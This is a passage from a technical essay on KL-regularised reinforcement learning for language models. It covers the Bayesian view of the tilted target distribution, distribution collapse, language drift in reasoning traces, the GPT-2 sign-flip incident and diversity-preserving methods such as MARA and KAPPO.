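Levine describes the general problem as an agent that takes excessive risks because it assumes it has some control over its environment. The fix is to hold the environment's probabilities constant and let only the policy change. In variational terms, this means maximising the same ELBO over a smaller family of distributions, in which the hotel accepts half of all bids regardless of what the agent prefers. An action's weight is then the exponential of its expected value, rather than the average of the exponentials used in the naive version. In the example, bidding gets a weight of exp(5), about 148, and the agent bids 5% of the time and earns an average of 0.79. Ziebart and colleagues derived the same recursion in 2010 from the principle that future states can't influence earlier actions.

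Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the agent's own tokens already has the repaired solution as its optimum, because it averages rewards over the environment's actual replies. However, the optimal policy is no longer the base model conditioned on success, and the bound can't reach the log evidence. On the scale of J, the naive posterior implies a value of 0.89, while the best real policy achieves 0.74.

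One token-level result still holds. Oh and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy, β · ln(p/π0) equals an action's advantage, which is the action's expected value minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. For the hotel agent, the advantage is +0.06 for booking and −0.24 for bidding. These values are the same whether or not a particular bid succeeds, so they measure the quality of the decision separately from luck. They also used the log ratio between released models and their reference policies to score agents' steps. Although real models only approximate the optimal policy, this score was better for choosing among eight attempts at a task than reward models trained for the purpose.

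The naive posterior is still in use. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) target it for agents whose weights they can't change, and include the environment's responses in the prior. Their method runs several copies of a task in parallel and keeps the more promising ones. Favouring lucky runs can make sense here, because a lucky run really happened and its result can be kept. An agent that gets only one attempt at a task, such as booking a room, can't select among runs in this way.

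### Where the analogy is loose

In ordinary statistics, a likelihood is a claim about how the data were generated, and the data can be evidence against it. Here, the designer sets O = 1 rather than observing it, and chooses the probability of O = 1 given each output. Levine concedes that the exponential likelihood "might at first seem like a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it because it produces a natural posterior.

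The designer also chooses how strong the evidence is. Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, which has the same effect as observing the same evidence 1/β times. With the inoffensiveness reward, for example, if two texts are inoffensive with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the evidence favours the first by 1.8 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the ratio rises to about 127,000 to 1, as if twenty independent judges had each passed the text. Because there is actually only one judge, any error in its verdict is also counted twenty times.

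KL-penalised training also doesn't represent uncertainty about parameters. A Bayesian who fits a neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and more data narrows that distribution. KL-penalised training produces a single set of weights. Its posterior is over outputs, and π0, r and β determine that posterior before training begins, so further training can bring the policy closer to it but can't narrow the posterior itself.

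### Uncertainty and exploration

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, base a broader criticism of "RL as inference" on this lack of uncertainty. An agent in an unfamiliar environment needs to try some actions to find out which are good. Their simplest example has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 2 or −2. All the others give slightly less than 1. The sensible plan is to try the second action once and then stick with whichever action is best. At worst, the total reward is 3 lower than if the agent had known the answer from the start.

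An agent that weights actions by the exponential of their expected reward rarely makes this test, because the second action's expected reward is 0. With ten actions and β = 0.1, it would try that action about once in 200,000 attempts. The second action has a one-half probability of being optimal, so the exponential weights are not the probabilities that each action is optimal, although they look like them.

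O'Donoghue and colleagues also describe a fix, called K-learning, which averages the exponential over the agent's uncertainty. At β = 1, the second action's weight becomes the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), or 3.76, compared with 2.72 for the first. The same averaging led the hotel agent to bid too often, but it helps here because the unknown payoff never changes and one trial reveals it, whereas the outcome of a bid is random every time.

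*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) builds on this criticism and shares an author with it. It replaces the exponential with the actual posterior probability that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action. This probability is usually too hard to compute, so the paper derives an approximation. In one example, a chain of L states has an uncertain reward at the far end. An agent that uses exponentiated rewards needs a number of attempts that grows like 2^L to reach the end, while the paper's agent reaches it on the first attempt. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched a standard agent's peak score with about half as much play.

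Neither paper undermines the theorem about the tilted distribution. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept the link between control and inference when the system is known, and a verifier or a frozen reward model is a known function that anyone can run on any output. But their argument rules out one reading of O, in which the tilted distribution states a belief about which output is best. If the rewards of the four bakery names are known, "Rye Smile" is the best name with probability 1, but the target at β = 1 gives it 4%. With no uncertainty left, the regularisation in the simplified method of Tarbouriech and colleagues vanishes, leaving only reward maximisation. The KL penalty therefore needs another justification, such as a wish to keep what the base model already does well.

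The criticism is stronger on two other points. First, any output can be scored, but a policy that learns only from its own samples still has to find the outputs that score well, and it gets no bonus for trying something new. Second, a learned reward model is an uncertain estimate of what people want, but the objective J treats its scores as exact.

### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view as the separation of modelling from inference, an idea they borrow from probabilistic programming. It lets the target distribution be chosen independently of the method used to sample from it. Modelling means defining the desired distribution by choosing a prior and a way to turn preferences into a likelihood, such as an exponential function or a hard yes-or-no filter. Inference means producing outputs from that distribution, or from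 something close to it, using a method such as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or sampling from the base model and discarding unacceptable outputs.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory offers limited guidance on modelling choices such as the value of β. But it does separate two kinds of failure that look alike to users. Suppose a model trained at β = 0.25 suggests "Rye Smile" every time someone asks for a bakery name. The target distribution gives that name a probability of 58%, so training has missed the target and the inference needs improvement. If the model suggests the name 58% of the time and the bakers hate it, the inference was fine and the fault lies in the reward, the prior or β.

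## What happens to the text when the prior term is removed?

Setting β to zero removes the KL penalty from J and leaves only the average reward, so the objective no longer favours staying close to the base model. Training still starts from the base model, which is one reason why reasoning models trained without a penalty often stay readable.

### The optimum at β = 0

If one output has a higher reward than all the others, the best policy always produces it. For the bakery names, it would produce "Rye Smile" every time. Any variety would lower the average reward. For example, moving 1% of the probability to "Daily Bread" would lower it from 2 to 1.99.

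Korbak and colleagues stress that without the prior term, the optimum is a single output, even if the optimiser explores perfectly by sampling every possible output equally often, and even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. For example, someone who asked for ten bakery names would get the best name ten times.

Several outputs can share the highest reward. Suppose another bakery has already taken "Rye Smile", which leaves "Daily Bread" and "Flour Power" with a reward of 1 each. A policy scores 1 whether it always gives the first, always gives the second or mixes them in any proportion.

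A verifier usually gives many outputs the same reward. For a maths problem, a tidy two-line solution, a rambling one, and a page of nonsense that happens to end in the right number all score equally. With even a tiny β, the optimum would keep the base model's relative probabilities for these outputs, so the nonsense would remain extremely rare. At β = 0, no term in the objective preserves variety or fluency.

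The optimiser, the starting point and luck determine which of the tied policies training reaches. If a policy writes "Daily Bread" 30% of the time and "Flour Power" 9%, training samples the first more often and so reinforces it more often. In the simplest case, where each name has its own adjustable score, even following the exact gradient of the average reward widens this lead as long as the policy still makes mistakes.

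An optimal policy may also not exist. Dymetman mentions rewards that approach an upper limit without reaching it. For example, if a reply of n words received a reward of 1 − 1/n, a policy could always do better by writing longer replies.

### What the penalty contains

The KL penalty splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β · H(π) + β · E[ln π0(y)]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −ln π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The other part is the average log probability that the base model assigns to the policy's outputs. Deleting the penalty therefore removes both a bonus for variety and a bonus for plausible text. The table shows the optimal policy for the bakery names at β = 1 with neither bonus, one of them, or both.

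| Output | Reward only | Reward and entropy | Reward and plausibility | Reward and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Daily Bread | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Flour Power | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Rye Smile | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.04 |

If only the entropy term is removed, the optimum is again a single output, though a more likely one. Removing the plausibility term instead makes the optimum proportional to exp(r/β), as if the base model had assigned every output equal probability. This is harmless when the only outputs are four sensible names, but it is a problem when the outputs are all possible strings of tokens, because nearly all of those are gibberish.

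Three failures are easy to confuse: distribution collapse, degeneration and drift. Distribution collapse is a loss of variety. A policy that always answers "Rye Smile" has collapsed, even though its English is perfect. Degeneration is a loss of fluency. A policy that produces a different string of gibberish every time has degenerated without collapsing. In drift, the wording moves away from ordinary language but still helps the model, for example by leading it to a correct answer. A model that switches between English and Chinese in the middle of a calculation has drifted.

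### Early evidence from text generation

Korbak and colleagues list reports of text losing fluency or diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. In the summarisation work, Paulus and colleagues based the reward on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Ziegler and colleagues quote that paper's conclusion that optimising a single metric like ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality".

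Ziegler and colleagues also printed samples from a GPT-2 model that they trained without a penalty. The model continued excerpts from novels, and the reward was the log odds that the text was a positive review, as estimated by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. One excerpt broke off at "had given her so much and she". Before training, the model continued it with phrases such as "had been unable to give it back". After training without a penalty, both printed samples contained the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The policy had collapsed, since the samples shared the same phrase, and it had also degenerated, since the phrase was incoherent.

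They then tried an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. The two samples for the same excerpt differed from each other, but they were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly" among repeated pieces of words. The decomposition predicts this because an entropy bonus restores variety but not plausibility. However, the evidence is only a few printed samples. Errors in the reward also contributed, because a classifier trained on product reviews was unlikely to score gibberish sensibly.

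### The sign-flip bug

An accident in the same project produced the opposite combination, fluent text with a very low reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that people disliked. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

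OpenAI explains that a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. But flipping both terms of J would give −E[r] + β · KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language and should produce gibberish. Fluent text requires −E[r] − β · KL, which keeps the penalty in its usual direction. The code probably reversed the whole modified reward, which already included the penalty, and separately reversed the penalty inside it, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out. According to both published accounts, the training still pulled the model toward natural language.

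On this reading, the target was π0(y) · exp(−r(y)/β)/Z, the base model tilted toward low reward. In the incident, the reward determined what the text was about while the base model kept it readable, so fluent text is not evidence that the reward is correct.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A verifier usually checks only the answer, so the wording of the trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

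*DeepSeek-R1* describes one large run in which the developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

This run did have a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. The penalty could slow drift between replacements, but after the first 400 of the run's 10,400 steps, it no longer measured the distance from the original base model.

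For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with supervised training on thousands of readable examples. They also added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, which in effect put one property of readable text back into the objective. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency steadily declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward barely changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores.

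Language mixing is not a clear case of drift away from human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. The base model had learned from text in several languages, so a stronger penalty might not have removed all of the mixing.

### How far can the wording drift?

Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers alone allows unlimited drift. They define drift as the forward KL from human language to the policy, averaged over prompts. Their proof uses a policy that writes the trace people would be least likely to write and then gives the correct answer. As this policy's share of a mixture with the starting model grows, the average reward never falls below its starting value, but the drift increases without limit. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples can't drift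 this far, because its loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

The proof shows only that the reward allows such policies. If β were positive, none of them would be optimal, because two traces that lead to the correct answer would have the same relative probabilities as in the base model. The optimal policy's divergence from the base model would also be at most −ln A, where A is the base model's success rate.

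Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach. They infer that training at the frontier can't keep reasoning readable without hurting performance. That inference goes well beyond the theorem, because their measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people solve half of a set of problems, and a policy writes correct and incorrect solutions exactly as people do but is right 99.9% of the time. Its drift is only 2.8 nats for a whole reply, and it would be 6.9 nats if people solved just one problem in a thousand. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their theorems don't show how much drift a useful level of reward requires.

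Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using either worked solutions or DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty. They ran each combination of model and training method five times. To measure readability, they showed parts of each trace, without the question, to three other small models and checked how often those models could guess the answer the trace was leading to.

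| Base model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training | Difference in readability at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

The last column gives the readability of the reinforcement learning traces minus that of the supervised ones, summed over the length of the trace. Reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. For example, one Llama model wrote about the cost of a dog instead of the cost of grooming the dog. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following one another's traces than models from separate supervised runs did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

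Sullivan and Koller propose that drift comes with learning something new. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer, while the other two models could solve very few at the start. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on three models and one dataset, and the supervised models had an advantage because they trained on human-written solutions.

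### Drift in larger models

Odd wording has also turned up in much larger models. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of a GPT-5 reasoning trace from an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which the line "Ear illusions." appears shortly before the model turns to its final code. According to GPT-5.3-Codex documentation quoted in *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. OpenAI has not published the full training objective for these models, so neither case can be attributed to a missing KL penalty.

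The evidence that DeepSeek's models write illegible reasoning is weaker than it first appeared. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were easier to read. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 test on a different company's servers and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original test. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original traces had scored above 7. Much of the gibberish may therefore have come from the way the first company ran the model.

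Two other studies find the same tendency. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models unfinished traces from 12 reasoning models and asked them to complete the tasks. The traces from the best-performing models were among the least helpful. This might be because strong models skip steps, rather than because they drift away from ordinary language. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) tested the effect of training more directly. Training on correctness alone lowered an automated readability score only slightly, by 2.1 points from a starting point above 90.

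### What the reward leaves out

Most rewards describe only the property the designer wants to change. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Writing a reward for everything else that makes text good would be very hard, but a base model has already learned much of it from ordinary text.

A base model's probabilities can also carry information about uncertainty. Suppose the correct answer is "1912" for 60% of a certain kind of question and "1913" for the rest. The base model can't tell which questions are which, so it answers "1912" 60% of the time and "1913" otherwise. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the best policy at β = 0 always answers "1912". This raises accuracy from 52% to 60%, but the model now gives "1912" a probability of 100%. A KL penalty reduces this overconfidence but doesn't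 eliminate it. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy answers "1912" 77% of the time.

Korbak and colleagues argue that keeping a full distribution over outputs is useful even in tasks such as translation and summarisation, where a user may want only the single best output. The distribution lets people measure how uncertain the model is, which matters in high-stakes uses. They add that a model's most likely output is often poor, and that methods which use the whole distribution can do better. Self-consistency, for example, samples several solutions and takes the most common answer.

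DeepSeek-R1-Zero benefited from varied outputs. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 77.9% with one sample to 86.7% with a vote among several, and a policy that always wrote the same solution would have gained nothing from voting. Variety is less useful when the reward is reliable and the policy has found the best output. For example, a user has little need for a second proof once a program has checked the first.

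## Does the KL penalty preserve diversity?

At any positive β, the exact optimum gives some probability to every output that the base model can produce, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents these nonzero probabilities as proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, another name for distribution collapse. This is true only in the strict sense that none of the probabilities reach zero. Models trained with the penalty often lose variety.

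Researchers offer two main explanations for the loss of diversity. The first is that the tilted distribution is itself narrow, so even a model that matched it perfectly would repeat itself. Fixing this requires a different reward or a different β. The second is that the tilted distribution is varied enough but training produces a narrower one, in which case the training method needs to change.

### Measured losses

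*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports the results of an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The study found that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied in wording and meaning, both among outputs for one prompt and across prompts. It found no meaningful difference for instruction following, so the loss of diversity depends on the task.

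The loss of diversity doesn't always come from reinforcement learning. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning. A KL penalty can't restore it, because the penalty measures distance from a reference policy that has already lost that diversity.

The penalty helps preserve diversity in at least one controlled setting. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, its paths kept getting less varied even after it solved every training problem. A KL penalty preserved more variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

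### When the target is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model can lose diversity by optimising its objective correctly. One reason is that a small β turns slight differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

Human disagreement disappears in the same way. Suppose labelers prefer one reply to another by three to one, and a reward model learns that ratio exactly. If the two replies are equally likely under the base model, the optimal policy also favors the first by three to one at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the odds are three to the twentieth power, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the policy would almost never write the reply that a quarter of the labelers preferred.

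When correct answers get the same reward, as they usually do with a verifier, a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, because they use a demanding standard under which a distribution is multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. If the aim is to keep the variety among the base model's correct answers, the target distribution preserves it exactly.

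When two groups of good outputs have different rewards, the right β can sometimes make them equally likely, as a β of about 0.13 would in the simulation described earlier. With three or more groups, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

Human judgments can also narrow the target. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour replies that a base model finds likely, even among replies that are equally correct. Suppose this bias adds α · ln π0(y) to the reward. The target then becomes proportional to

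π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

so the base model's own preferences get sharper as β shrinks. "Daily Bread" is 3.3 times as likely as "Flour Power" under the base model. With α = β, it would be 11 times as likely under the target, and with α = 4β, about 410 times.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding an entropy bonus of weight η alongside the KL penalty changes the exponent on π0(y) from 1 to β/(β + η), which flattens the base model's preferences. The bonus also means the reward is divided by β + η instead of β, so low-reward outputs become more likely too.

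The 2025 preprint said that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and base probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), differs slightly, saying that the regulariser helps determine the target's shape and determines which divergence training minimises. It still concludes that, under common settings, both forward and reverse KL penalties tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

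### Changing the target: MARA

If the target is the problem, one can choose another. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all good outputs end up equally likely. It sets a threshold for a good reward and picks an anchor z, the output above the threshold that the base model finds most likely. Every output y above the threshold then gets the reward

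r(z) + β · ln( π0(z)/π0(y) )

The extra reward exactly offsets the output's lower base probability. For the bakery names at β = 0.25, with a threshold of 1, the anchor is "Daily Bread":

| Output | Base model | Original reward | Original target | MARA reward | MARA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Daily Bread | 0.30 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Flour Power | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
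| Rye Smile | 0.01 | 2 | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.33 |

"Rye Smile" loses its lead because MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold.

A more serious worry is that MARA removes the base model's influence over which good outputs to prefer. On a maths problem, the exact target would give a page of nonsense that ends in the right number the same probability as a clear solution, and there are far more such pages than clear solutions. A run that starts from a fluent model will rarely sample them, which may be why the problem doesn't show up in the experiments.

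The clearest of those experiments asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and learned the format just as well.

This is mixed evidence for the narrow-target explanation. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. If the base model strongly prefers 1, a policy that almost always answers 1 may be close to the target, and MARA helps by moving the target. But some runs settled on 2, reversing the base model's preference. The exact optimum doesn't do this at any β, so those runs missed the target.

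The results on more realistic tasks are modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, then counted how many of ten replies to a test prompt were meaningfully different.

| Model | Distinct replies out of ten | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, the method that MARA modifies | 3.88 | 1.28 |
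| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 4.62 | 1.60 |

The standard errors are about 0.25 for the counts and 0.1 for the scores, so only the forward KL version clearly stands out. The ordinary methods barely reduced the count in the first place. On another measure, based on how similar the replies are in meaning, every trained model's replies were less varied than the base model's, and MARA was no better than the others.

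In a drug discovery test with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But the standard method found 6,746 with a different setting of its main parameter, and its best result on one of the harder tests was higher than MARA's.

### When training misses the target

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept the filtered model as the right goal but attribute the loss of diversity to the way reinforcement learning approximates it. Reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL from the policy to a target, and they argue that this concentrates the policy on some likely regions of the target and neglects others. This behaviour is called "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak in a distribution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also criticise the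 mode-seeking reverse KL when explaining why pass@k often falls as single-attempt accuracy rises.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that minimising the reverse KL in general concentrates a distribution on one peak of its target. They first fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, which it can't match exactly. Minimising the reverse KL put the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretched it across both and the low-probability region between them. When they instead fitted a flexible distribution with a separate probability for every outcome, minimising either divergence recovered both peaks, because each divergence is zero only at an exact match. On this view, a large neural network is flexible enough that the direction of the KL shouldn't matter much.

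That argument applies only to where a perfect optimiser ends up. When β is small, a policy can miss most of the target and still come close to the maximum J. Suppose a policy covers only a fraction m of the target's probability and keeps the right proportions within that part. Its reverse KL to the target is −ln m (the forward KL would be infinite), so its J is below the maximum by −β · ln m. At β = 0.001, a policy that misses 99% of the target's probability loses less than 0.005 in J. With a verifier, half a percentage point of extra accuracy would more than make up for that loss.

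The two groups also tested different changes. GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the reverse KL in the penalty, which measures distance from the base model, with a forward KL, and the policy in the "1 or 2" task still collapsed. Kruszewski and colleagues instead change the divergence between the policy and the target, and they report better coverage on a theorem-proving benchmark. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward with a forward KL penalty doesn't minimise the forward KL from any fixed target, so the two changes aren't equivalent. The collapse they observed is therefore not evidence against the approach of Kruszewski and colleagues.

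*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average-reward term causes mode collapse. According to the paper, the KL penalty only counteracts this effect and needs careful tuning to preserve diversity.

### Targets that a language model can't match

A language model can miss its target distribution because no setting of its weights would produce it. The target's probability for the next token depends on the soft value, which summarises how good the possible continuations are. This value may be slow to compute even when a verifier can check a finished text quickly.

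Suppose the base model writes a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables and then guesses a value for each. The verifier can check almost instantly whether those values make the formula true. The filtered model always writes values that do, so its probabilities for the first value must depend on how many solutions begin with "true" and how many with "false". A network with the filtered model's probabilities could solve any solvable formula by writing out an answer from left to right without backtracking, which no known fast method can do.

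Lin and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) summarizes it as showing that some next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute and are NP-hard even to approximate. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) concludes that, in practice, a left-to-right model may need to be much slower or much larger.

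These are worst cases, but Dymetman notes that researchers suspect that even simple verifiers, such as a check for a particular word, produce filtered models that an autoregressive network can't match exactly. The network might still come very close, though.

### The bigram experiment

Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are correct. The base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. Its choice of the third token can't depend directly on the first, so it can't represent the filtered model.

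Dymetman maximised J by exact gradient ascent, with no sampling noise:

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's entropy falls from about 3.1 nats near the base model to 0.04, while the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. Dymetman measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. At small β, the policy's distance from the filtered model settles near 0.67, although a direct search found a bigram policy at a distance of 0.37. Across eight random base models, the average distance at β = 0.02 was 0.70.

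Dymetman also computed the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model. It spreads its probability widely, but its third token depends only on the second, and it matches the first just 39% of the time. A bigram policy whose first and third tokens always match can produce at most three different sequences, because the second token has to determine the first. Repeating the same token three times is one way to do this. Once accuracy matters enough, a bigram policy therefore has to lose most of its variety.

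But they don't force the policy to write only one sequence. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 together make up about 51% of the filtered model's probability. A bigram policy can mix them in those proportions and be right every time, with a J 0.67β below the filtered model's. The sequence 000 alone makes up about 33%, so a policy that always writes it has a J 1.11β below the filtered model's. The mixture is better at every β, but only by 0.04 at β = 0.1 and 0.004 at β = 0.01, and gradient ascent ended up at the single-sequence policy instead.

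So the last step of the collapse is a failure of optimisation, and another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β when the policy was a full trigram model, which can represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Early in training, the objective rises steeply with accuracy. This apparently pushes the policy toward a few correct sequences, and the penalty is then too weak to push it back.

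### Telling the explanations apart

With a verifier, pass@k offers a simple test. For any prompt that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, the tilted distribution has a higher success rate at every positive β. It therefore has a higher pass@k for every k. If training with a verifier and a KL penalty pushes pass@k below the base model's, a narrow target can't be the reason, and training must have missed it. (Many reasoning models train with little or no penalty, and a later section takes up their case.)

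A learned reward model rarely gives two outputs exactly the same score, and the target distribution can easily be narrow. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, a reward gap of 2.3β makes the higher-scoring one ten times as likely under the target. If the scores of acceptable replies typically differ by much more than that, even perfect training will produce a repetitive model. Training with a different divergence between policy and target, or with a more flexible network, would only bring the policy closer to this narrow target.

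Lowering β makes both problems worse. It narrows the target whenever rewards differ, and it reduces the penalty for missing the target. Skobelev and colleagues give a way to quantify the second effect. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical, and prove that a model's collision probability differs from its target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. Their theorem uses the forward KL, but the same bound holds for the reverse KL because the proof uses total variation distance, which is symmetric.

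A policy's J falls short of the maximum by β times its reverse KL divergence from the target. Its collision probability therefore differs from the target's by at most √(shortfall/β). If training gets within 0.001 of the maximum J at β = 0.1, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall gives a bound of 1, which doesn't rule out complete collapse.

Skobelev and colleagues distinguish the gap that remains even when a model reaches its objective's optimum from the error due to learning with limited data. Their experiments study the second of these in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four small language models on answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of human respondents. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming tasks, some models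 were initially less varied than human programmers and others were more varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

Language models therefore don't inherently lose variety. But supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL from the human distribution, which heavily penalises assigning very low probability to common human answers. Variety won't necessarily recover in the same way under reinforcement learning.

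### Spending less effort on easy problems

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through differences between prompts. It uses "sharpening" to mean concentrating probability on solutions the model can already find. In ordinary training, raising the success rate from 90% to 100% on an easy problem counts as much as raising it from 0% to 10% on a hard one, and the first is usually easier.

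They replace the average reward with pass@k and keep the KL penalty. The optimum is still a tilted distribution, but each prompt now has its own effective β:

β_eff = β / ( k · (1 − μ)^(k−1) )

where μ is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. A high success rate makes β_eff large, so the policy stays close to the base model on easy problems. Solving their equation for μ at β = 0.25 gives the following success rates:

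| Base success rate | Optimum for pass@1 | Optimum for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 36% | 27% |
| 10% | 86% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 54% |

The pass@8 objective weights the hardest problem more heavily and the easier ones much less. A policy that solves the easiest problem half the time already has a 99.6% chance of solving it within eight attempts, so there is little left to gain.

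β_eff is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so ordinary training can reach this optimum with a separate β for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues turned this into a method called KAPPO, which first estimates the base model's success rates from samples. In tests on mathematics and code, KAPPO matched a method that optimises pass@k directly and generated only a fraction as many answers.

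The pass@k objective doesn't make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. That requires changing the reward, as MARA does, or the reference distribution, as *SAGE* (2026) does. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty to protect against reward hacking but reshapes the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning.

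## Which other training methods aim at the same target?

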